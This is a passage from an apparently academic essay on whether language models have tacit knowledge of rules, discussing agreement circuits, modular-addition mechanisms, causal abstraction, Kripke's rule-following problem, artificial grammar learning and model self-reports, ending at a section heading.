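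For a single kind of pair, the choice of units was fairly stable. The sets chosen from two halves of the examples overlapped by 63% to 95%, where 1% would be expected by chance. Switching off these units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek.

Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other and only 6% to 8% with other parts of grammar. No unit belonged to the sets for all 67 kinds of pair. The models therefore don't seem to have a general grammar component, but different kinds of agreement may share a mechanism.

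This is weaker evidence of a common cause than the circuit in Pythia-1B. Two sets that share a fifth of their units are still mostly different, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether the shared units are the ones that matter. As a control, they also swapped words to make sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units that responded to these sentences overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is close to the overlap between some kinds of agreement. Some of the overlap among agreement units may therefore come from units that respond to anything unexpected.

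The overlap is smaller across languages. In Gemma, English shared about 10% of its agreement units with Russian and 2% with Chinese. A comparison of subject-verb agreement in 57 languages found more sharing between languages with similar grammar. Among the 90 languages with data, Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of their units, and Tamil and Breton shared none. Yao and colleagues mention a more direct finding by Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà, who identified one attention head that carries number in both English and Spanish.

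A model might not have one mechanism for all languages. A Russian verb in the past tense agrees with its subject in gender, and the word that links a Chinese numeral to a noun depends on things such as the shape of the object. Someone who speaks English and Chinese doesn't know one rule that covers both. The evidence is stronger for tacit knowledge of number agreement in English than for tacit knowledge of agreement in general. On Davies's account, a speaker can have the first without the second.

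A model's performance also depends on how much text it was trained on. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes minimal-pair tests of 42 models, in which scores were high for widely written languages and dropped sharply for others. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones but showed the same drop.

### Invented languages

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. In its strong form, the criticism is that these models only recombine familiar sequences of words. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this with invented languages whose rules break the usual patterns of natural languages. They described the rules in ordinary English and gave no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama,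 and Qwen with and without written-out reasoning, and collected 50 answers per rule from each of these five setups.

The easiest tasks used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition, the prompt included the list but asked for a story in ordinary English. In another, it presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's output was 0.2% in the first condition and 57% in the second, so the model was not just repeating unusual material from the prompt. Llama, the only model not trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the conditions.

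In a second group of tasks, models had to add an extra, irrelevant verb with the ending "-qw" after every verb. When the instructions also said that the extra verb must be unrelated in meaning to the first, the pairs became less similar in meaning in every model. This goes against the strong tendency of neighbouring verbs in ordinary text to be related.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages, with about 15 to 17 requirements to satisfy at once. In one, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so copying the endings gives the wrong meaning. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. In the other, the correct answer is mostly digits and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to the right answer, Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o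 had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen with reasoning sometimes produced exactly the right answer.

These results rule out the strong charge for at least some models. The correct answers were unlike normal text, and a search of eight large training collections for 19 fragments of the prompts and answers found only one, in unrelated contexts. Zimmerman and colleagues add that they examined only outputs, so they can't say what mechanism produced the successes, or whether a model that failed didn't grasp the rule or grasped it but couldn't apply it.

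The study provides less evidence about implicit knowledge of grammar than it may seem to, because its models had the rules in writing, like the boys with their grammar books. Nobody gave Pythia-1B the rule for agreement. A model could be able to follow a written rule in an unfamiliar language without having learned an unwritten one, or the reverse. The story task also barely tests grammar, since filling a text with listed letter pairs doesn't require any sentence structure. The translation tasks test it more directly, because a correct answer has to preserve tense, possession and word order.

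### Competence and performance in a text predictor

Under Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, a speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is" when tired can still know the rule for subject-verb agreement. Whether this distinction applies to language models is disputed.

Those who apply it point to failures that disappear under better conditions. Millière describes an exchange about nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2 XL did worse than chance on these, and concluded that transformers are fundamentally limited in handling such nesting. Andrew Lampinen objected that the people in the comparison had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received none. He gave another model, Chinchilla, a few example sentences first, and it did better than people even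 on the hardest cases. He also found that people were close to chance on the first few difficult sentences they saw.

A few examples can't teach English agreement from scratch, so Chinchilla must already have had most of what it needed. But the examples all followed one pattern, so they might have helped it find a shortcut for that pattern. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a similar dispute over models that do badly when asked directly whether a sentence is grammatical but much better on minimal pairs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the distinction because one test can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out.

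The opposing view is that a system built to predict text has no competence behind its performance. People usually make mistakes for a temporary reason, such as distraction or overloaded memory, and do better with more time. A language model does the same arithmetic whenever it gets the same text, and it never gets tired. Its probabilities also reflect much besides grammar, including facts, style and word frequency, and nothing in its training requires it to separate these. Millière, who is sympathetic to the models, agrees that a model's failure on an unfair test isn't quite what generative linguists mean by a performance failure.

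Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition think models are irrelevant to their subject for a related reason. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that if speakers' competence differs greatly from what they say, a model trained to imitate what they say is unlikely to acquire that competence. Chomsky told Millière that language models "can tell us nothing about language, language acquisition, human cognition, anything". This claim is about what we can learn about people from models, and it could be true even if models have a grammatical competence of their own, organised in some non-human way.

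Other linguists reject the demand for a hidden competence. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) takes up the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak's view that language is "the totality of texts" and that frequency is its organising principle. If so, critics who want models to show knowledge of a "deep structure" are asking for something only their own theory requires. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) similarly objects to judging models by how well they fit one theory of language. On Mańczak's view, neither models nor people have any competence beyond their use of text. Defenders of this view and Chomsky's followers can therefore agree that a model only predicts text but disagree about whether it has learned a language.

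Millière and Buckner think the claim that a language model "only predicts text" rests on what they call the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Pythia-1B was trained only to predict the next token, yet it developed neurons that respond to plural subjects and an attention head that passes this information on. Researchers have to examine a network to find out whether it has such parts, since they can't tell from its training goal.

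This suggests a way to apply the distinction to models without using it to excuse every mistake. Millière proposes that the closest equivalent to a performance failure is a case where a network has a mechanism for a rule, but the mechanism misreads its input or another mechanism outweighs it. Researchers can check for such cases by examining the network's internal activity. For example, the mistakes that Pythia-1B still makes at the end of training all occur where the noun between the subject and the verb differs in number from the subject. Researchers could read the single weighted sum that normally carries the subject's number in those sentences. If it is still correct, the model has the right information and something later overrides it. If it matches the other noun instead, the fault lies in how the model finds the subject, and it would be harder to say that the model knows the rule but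 failed to use it.

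## Whether evidence from inside a model settles which rule it has

Researchers can learn something about Pythia-1B's grammar by reading a weighted sum in the model only if they can work out which rule the mechanism follows. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no fact about an individual person or machine settles which rule that person or machine follows.

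### Plus and quus

Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gives as

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as plus. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 and asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

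Unlike Quine's two grammars, which agreed on every sentence, plus and quus give different answers to this sum, so the fact that she was already disposed to answer 125 might seem to show which rule she was following. Kripke replied first that her dispositions cover only finitely many sums, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. His second reply was that she is also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, some function other than addition fits her dispositions better, and a purely dispositional account implies that she computes that function perfectly.

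Kripke thought machines had the same problem. A calculator is finite too, and its parts can melt or slip. We call this a malfunction because we know what the designer intended. Without that knowledge, we could equally say that the calculator was correctly computing an unusual function.

The internal-state view seems to offer a way to tell which rule a model has. Someone who computes quus must do something different when a number reaches 57. If a single mechanism in the model handles numbers both below and above 57, and nothing in it checks for 57, that is a reason to say that the model adds.

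### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found such a mechanism in a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 68 + 57 is 125, so the correct answer is 12. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

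At first the network memorised those sums and got most of the others wrong, much like the reader List. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. The general mechanism had formed before this jump, which came as training removed the memorised answers.

The mechanism places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The network uses five such circles with different step sizes. On one of them, each step is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. The network computes Kripke's sum on this circle as follows.

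1. The network represents 68 by the angle 68 × 44.6°, which is 152.9° after dropping full turns, and 57 by 22.3°. It uses the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. It combines these using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Here that gives (−0.890 × 0.925) − (0.455 × 0.379) = −0.996, which is the cosine of 175.2°, the sum of the two angles. A similar identity gives the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the cosine of 175.2° − (c × 44.6°). The answer 12 also lies at 175.2°, so it scores 1. The answer 13 scores 0.71, but 20 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6° come to almost a full turn.
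4. It adds up the scores from the five circles. If all five have equal weight, 12 scores 5, 20 scores about 1.4 and 13 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, which correspond to the five circles, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

This is good evidence of a causal common factor, because the same steps produce the answer to every sum and none of them treats numbers above 57 differently. But one could also rule out quus here by testing all 12,769 sums. Evidence from inside the model matters more for Quine's question of how to choose between methods that give the same answers.

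### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks trained on modular addition can use two different methods. They call the method described above the Clock algorithm. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Their other method, the Pizza algorithm, takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles.

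The two methods also predict different scores. If w is the size of a step, the score for answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. When three circles in one network were isolated one at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. So two networks can choose the same answers by different methods, but the difference appears in a disposition, as Quine said it must. Detecting it requires recording the scores as well as the answers, and knowing what pattern to look for.

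Later work disputes that there are two methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues released. In the first layer of both, the sums formed the disc expected from the Pizza algorithm. After comparing hundreds of other networks, they concluded that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm, despite their low-level differences.

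Part of this dispute is about how much detail a description should include. Both kinds of network use the positions of numbers on circles, so they may be alike at Peacocke's level 1.5 even if their steps differ. The dispute is also about what happens in particular layers, which researchers had not settled even for networks this small. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked one step of the Pizza algorithm only by listing the corresponding layer's outputs for every input, so they knew what function the layer computed but not how it computed it.

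### What a probe adds

In larger networks, researchers usually begin with a probe, but a probe can learn a task by itself. For example, a probe for parts of speech might memorise that "walk" is a verb. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with extra layers, even when their accuracy on parts of speech was similar.

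Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task, can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether random labels guarantee that success on the control task comes from the probe alone.

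Even a perfectly selective probe would leave open whether the network uses the information.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more demanding standard. Under it, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects, each either identical or different, and has to judge whether the two pairs are alike in that respect. If one pair is two identical diamonds and the other is two different faces, the correct answer is no.

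One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second pair matches, and the output is yes if B₁ = B₂. Researchers can run the algorithm on one set of objects but replace B₁ with the value it has for another set. In the example, this would change B₁ from "same" to "different" and the answer from no to yes. They make the corresponding swap in the network by replacing the activations they think play the role of B₁. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

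This is close to a precise version of Davies's mirror condition, since it compares the causal structure of a system with the structure of a theory. But researchers have to specify which activations correspond to B₁. In one network that had learned the task, B₁ corresponded to a set of weighted sums of neurons, not to any set of individual neurons. Researchers find such sums by training a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables, and this training creates a problem.

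*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof makes a few further assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. Under this assumption, the activations preserve everything about the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, work out what the algorithm would do after the swap, and choose activations that lead the network to that answer. The map is then performing the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

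Their experiments went further than the theorem by matching algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". With a complex map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained language models with random weights.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem. They argued that, on a simple enough definition of computing, almost any physical object computes almost anything. The usual reply was that the object must also have the right causal structure. Geiger and colleagues read the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because it applies even to definitions that require such a structure.

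### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

A search of a network that computes XOR found 85 circuits, parts of the network that could still compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR. A second search started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the network that matched one of them perfectly when activations were swapped between inputs. Each algorithm had some matches.

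A network can have several overlapping parts that could each do the job alone, so the 85 circuits are not 85 rival rules. The perfect matches for two algorithms are a more serious problem. Davies and Budding hoped that we could use evidence about causes to choose between rules that give the same output for every input, but here both algorithms pass the standard test.

It isn't clear how the number of circuit interpretations scales with model size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000. When networks learned several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so their size would raise the number and their range of tasks would lower it. Later papers treat the problem as real. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations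 Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the maps between a network and an algorithm as not unique.

### Simpler maps

An obvious fix is to allow only simple maps, such as weighted sums. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this in 2025. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, complex maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, while linear maps did so only as the model learned the task. But they could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps, and there is evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly.

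Simple maps can also make a model appear to have a rule it lacks. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, searched Pythia-1B for a rule that nobody follows, on which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. The model's activations have one direction that separates men from women and another that makes a plural verb more likely. The map linked these directions so that a difference in gender affected the verb, but the model does not link them itself.

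Their other example is addition. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so you carry a 1 to the tens. If a model stores whether to carry, replacing this value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map that made such changes in Llama 3.1 8B. But when they removed the two dimensions the map picked out, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. It can evidently add without them, although another part of the model may have compensated.

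Removing a supposed mechanism is therefore a useful check on the results of swapping it. Geometry provides another check. For real agreement in number, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects can be the same one that pushes the verb toward singular or plural, whereas in the parasitic cases the two directions were perpendicular.

The evidence for the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B is stronger by comparison, because the model lost most of its preference for the right verb without the circuit. The edits to OthelloGPT's representation of the board are also fairly safe from this objection, because researchers did not fit them to the moves that followed. A probe could find a direction that happened to change some unrelated output, but it is very unlikely that such a direction would produce the right set of legal moves on a thousand different boards by chance.

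### Conditions on the state

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes conditions for saying that a network has a model of whatever produced its data.

- A simple function, such as a weighted sum, must be able to read the model from the network's activations.
- The model must be learned, so an equally simple function must not be able to read it from the input.
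- It must be emergent, so an equally simple function must not be able to read it from the output.
- It must be causal, so changing it must change some aspect of the output in a predictable way.

A table that lists the next board for every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves does not qualify, however accurate it is, but OthelloGPT's record of disc colours plausibly does. Its record of which squares are full probably doesn't count as learned, since the list of moves shows this directly.

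The conditions exclude some real mechanisms. In the modular addition network, the angle for a + b is easy to read from the scores for the possible answers, so it would not count as emergent, yet the network certainly uses it. The emergence condition excludes states that the task makes unsurprising, so failing it is little evidence that a state is absent. Li and colleagues also limit their definition to the state of the world and leave the effects of actions for later work, so a network could meet every condition for the Othello board without this settling which rules it has.

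A match should also hold for new inputs. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the complex map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, so it had not found a general mechanism. Geiger and colleagues accept that even an unrestricted match is a kind of implementation, because it lets someone control the network. But they think it explains little unless it helps to predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child really compares two relations, she should succeed with up and down arrows as well as with faces.

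This is probably the most useful repair, but any set of new cases is also finite. A map that works for a thousand new names might fail on the next one, so the sceptic can ask the quus question again about maps. One reply is that a mechanism with no special exception is simpler, and scientists prefer simpler hypotheses elsewhere. Kripke did not accept this reply, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is already a fact that they are about.

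### Being wrong

Philosophers often add that the state must represent something, which means that the system must use the state to track some property and that the state can be wrong. The first requirement excludes board states that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. The second brings back Kripke's point about mistakes. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. We want to say that its internal state is wrong about that pair. But an algorithm with an exception for that pair fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network never makes a mistake. This algorithm is to "same" what quus is to "plus", and it will always score higher than the ordinary rule on a test that measures only how accurately an algorithm fits the network.

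Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the less accurate description. It may be simpler and so predict better, or the odd answer may count as an error that some larger system tends to correct. The second reason fits networks during training, when each wrong prediction leads to a correction. If the odd pair came up again, further training would push the network towards the simple algorithm.

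But training corrects only the cases it includes. The modular addition network trained on 30% of the sums, and an enormous number of functions fit those. Addition is the standard for the rest because the researchers meant to teach addition. Nobody wrote a grammar to serve as the standard for a language model, so one has to look to what the people who wrote the text would count as a mistake.

### Models and people

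People depend on outside standards too. In Kripke's own solution, we say someone means plus when her answers agree with her community's, and the community corrects her when they don't. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) likewise looks for an answer in the norms of language. People take part in this practice by correcting each other and accepting correction, whereas a trained network that no longer changes does not learn from its errors. This makes it harder to say that the network itself is trying to follow the rule, but no harder to say which mechanism produced an answer.

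Evidence about which rule a system has is potentially much better for models than for people. Researchers can give a network the same input a thousand times, swap one state, remove another and retrain a copy. Evans had to depend on finding patients whose brain injuries happened to remove the right words. But the results about circuits and maps are not specific to artificial networks, so a neuroscientist who could record and change every neuron in a speaker's brain would face the same choice between descriptions.

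Some of that choice is harmless. Méloux and colleagues compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make identical predictions. If two descriptions of a network predict the same result for every intervention, including removal and retraining, it isn't obvious that they differ in any way that matters. But descriptions that match on the swaps already tried may still differ on other tests. The supposed carry in Llama passed the swapping test but failed the removal test, so the indeterminacy in that case came from stopping the tests too early.

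## What a model's own statements about its rules can show

Researchers can ask a chatbot which rule it follows instead of searching its activations for one. OthelloGPT can't answer such a question because it can only output squares. A chatbot's answer may be wrong about what the model does, or right only by coincidence if it doesn't come from the state that produces the behaviour. Psychologists have had both problems with people's answers since the 1960s.

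### Sorting strings without stating the rules

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber reported experiments on people who learned a made-up finite-state grammar for strings of letters. One can draw such a grammar as points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Every path from the entrance to an exit spells a grammatical string. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, describe the usual procedure. People first memorise some grammatical strings and hear nothing about a grammar. The experimenter then tells them that complicated rules fixed the order of the letters, without saying what the rules are, and asks them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

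The strings look arbitrary. In one experiment, "xmxrtvtm" followed one grammar, "xmvrxrm" followed another, and "xmtvvxrm" broke the rules of both. People still judge whether strings follow the rules more accurately than the 50% they would get by guessing. Dienes and Perner give the score in Reber's first study as 69%, though Davies's encyclopedia article gives 79%. Macmillan's psychology textbook chapter *Implicit Learning* puts the usual range at 60–70%. The same people can say very little about the rules. Reber and others concluded that people can learn abstract rules unconsciously.

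But 50% may be the wrong baseline. Rolf Reber and Pierre Perruchet (2003), in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, collected the scores of untrained people who had sorted the strings in 16 experiments. These ranged from 45% to 60%, presumably because some strings look more regular than others. A trained group that scores 60% may therefore have learned nothing, so researchers have to compare its score with that of an untrained group that sorted the same strings.

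Asking people for rules may be a poor way to find out what they have learned. Someone might notice that the letter M is often followed by T, use this consciously, and not mention it because it doesn't seem like a rule. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested this by focusing on pairs of neighbouring letters. In one experiment, people were extremely bad, though better than chance, at rejecting strings that put permissible pairs in the wrong places, which suggests that they relied mostly on the pairs. In another, people said which pairs they recognised, and the knowledge they showed seemed sufficient to explain their scores on a standard sorting test. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, similarly found that people's judgments about isolated parts of strings could account for how well they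 sorted whole ones.

If this is right, the participants' knowledge was less hidden and less like a grammar than Reber thought. They had many small pieces of knowledge, somewhat like OthelloGPT's detectors, and they couldn't state the grammar because they had never learned it. But a recognition test may be too sensitive. A pair of letters can feel familiar to someone who doesn't realize she knows anything about it, and the test would count this as explicit knowledge.

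Dienes and Perner avoid some of this difficulty by asking people how confident they are in each answer. They separate knowledge of the rules from knowledge of one's own ability to judge. English speakers don't know most of the rules of their grammar, but they know they can tell a good sentence from a bad one. People who have just learned an artificial grammar may lack both kinds of knowledge. If so, they will be as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, and will judge well even when they think they are guessing.

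Studies of people's confidence in their answers have had mixed results. In a 1992 study by Chan, people who had only memorised strings were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, while the confidence of people who had searched for rules was strongly related to their accuracy. Manza and Reber later found that people who had only memorised strings were also more confident when they were right. In two other studies, people scored well above chance on answers they described as guesses. In one of these, producing random numbers while sorting made people's confident answers less accurate but did not affect their guesses, so the two kinds of answer probably draw on different knowledge.

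### Models that put a learned rule into words

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) ran a similar experiment on a language model in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*. They used strings of five words labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and trained GPT-3 further on the labels until it got over 90% right for ten kinds of rule. The tests included tricky strings, such as one with "parisian" where the rule required "paris". The researchers then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to state the rule in its own words.

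When Sherburn and colleagues asked GPT-3 to state the rule it was following, it never did so correctly in 200 attempts. After extra training on correct explanations of other examples, it still scored 0% for seven of the ten kinds of rule and above 15% for only one. Thomas Nagel had suggested that speakers who can't state a rule of grammar will recognise it when they see it. When GPT-3 was offered a choice between the right rule and a wrong one, it did better than chance for only about half of the rules.

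GPT-4 did much better. With examples in the prompt and no extra training, it stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three kinds of rule it applied best. Under the same conditions, GPT-3 was correct 7% of the time and a smaller model 1%. Both GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models now, and the jump between them suggests that such scores depend heavily on the model.

GPT-3 may have failed partly because it had not learned quite the rules the researchers had in mind. Sherburn and colleagues estimated how well the training carried over to new kinds of tricky string by leaving out one kind at a time. When they left out strings with added formatting marks, the model got more than 90% of them right for only three of the ten rules. A model with a messier rule than "contains the word 'lizard'" might have no short description to give, just as people who know pairs of letters can't state a grammar.

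GPT-4's success has the opposite weakness, because the examples were in its context when it stated the rule, and it could have worked out the rule from them as an outsider could. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, tested four models on arithmetic functions and translation, and found that a model can learn from examples without being able to describe them, and the reverse. Some models learned well from examples but could not explain their own predictions, while others produced useful descriptions of a task but could not learn it from a human-written description.

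In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names. One function divides a number by 3 and rounds down, so the model was trained on thousands of cases like 19 becoming 6. They never trained it to say what a function did. In a new conversation with no examples in the prompt, the model could often write a correct definition. It could also find the input that gives a certain output, but it failed to learn some of the functions.

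The same method worked for places. Another set of models learned only the distances and directions between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked, they could say the city was Paris and answer questions about its food, although no single training example identified the city.

Treutlein and colleagues think it unlikely that the model recalled its training examples and worked out the function only when asked, because GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 examples in the prompt and asked it to answer without written reasoning. The model's definition therefore probably depends on something it learned in training, but it may not use the same thing to calculate the function's outputs. Training could have changed the model in two separate ways, one that lets it turn 19 into 6 and another that links the function's name to the phrase "divide by 3".

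### A description of the wrong method

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku described a different method from the one it had used to add 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

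Claude's description of its method as carrying fits its answers, because carrying gives the same sums as the method it used. Sherburn and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it correctly describes what the model does in a wide enough range of cases, so they would have to accept this one. Their standard therefore tests only whether the model's answers conform to the stated rule. Only evidence from inside the model could show that the description was false.

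The false description isn't surprising. Claude's training text contains many explanations by people of how people carry when adding. Claude learned to add from other examples, and nothing in that training required it to describe its own method. Similarly, a model that can recite the rules of chess has explicit knowledge of them, but it may not use them to choose its moves. This would help explain how it might still make illegal moves.

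People, too, have given plausible but false explanations of their own behaviour in psychological experiments. Some failed to notice that an experimenter had secretly swapped what they chose for something else.

### What makes a report introspective

A report has to meet further conditions before it counts as evidence about the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four, including these three. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. Claude's correct statement that it is a transformer isn't grounded, because Claude learned to say so in training and not by inspecting its design. The state must also influence the report internally, so a report doesn't qualify if the model noticed its own odd behaviour by rereading what it had written.

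Lindsey's last condition is that the model represent the state as its own. Suppose researchers stimulate the part of a model that makes it more likely to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about", and then say "love" because the stimulation made that word more likely. The answer would be accurate and grounded, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself.

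One test for introspection is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and trained other models on the same information about that behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the others could. This is evidence that they used something the others lacked, but it may not have been knowledge of a rule. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict what it would do by running the same computation and reading off the result. Similarly, a speaker can find out what she would say by silently starting to say it, without learning anything about the rules of her grammar.

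In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested whether models have special access to their own knowledge of grammar. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences, as in tests with minimal pairs. If a model's answers draw on its own knowledge of grammar, they should match its own probabilities better than another model's. After the researchers accounted for how similar the two models were, the answers showed no such advantage. A model asked about a sentence seems to judge it much as a similar model would, without special access to the probabilities that guide its own writing.

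These results don't contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves. Another paper by Song and colleagues proposes a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than any an outsider could make using no more computation.

### Reports of hidden preferences

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues designed a test in 2025 that makes it much harder to guess the right report. They trained models to make choices for fictitious characters with randomly generated preferences. A model might have to choose a hotel for a character, given each hotel's distance from the centre, room size, rating, noise level and age. The character's liking for a hotel x is

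U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the hotel's value for one of the five features, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that feature's range, and pᵢ is the weight that the character gives it. A negative weight for noise means that the character prefers quiet hotels. The training contained only choices and never mentioned the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature, on a scale from −100 to 100.

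The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights their choices revealed. After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report some preferences correctly, the correlation for other preferences rose to about 0.75. Common sense can't explain these correlations, because the weights were random and a character was as likely to love noise as to hate it.

This is the closest experiment so far to asking a model for a rule that it learned only by example. But Plunkett and colleagues recognise that the model's reports might come from stored information about its preferences, rather than from observing its choices as it makes them. That may not matter much here, because a report that came from the same stored weights as the choices would still show what guides those choices. The greater worry is that the model stores the information in two separate forms, one that affects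 its choices and one that it can report.

### Planting a concept

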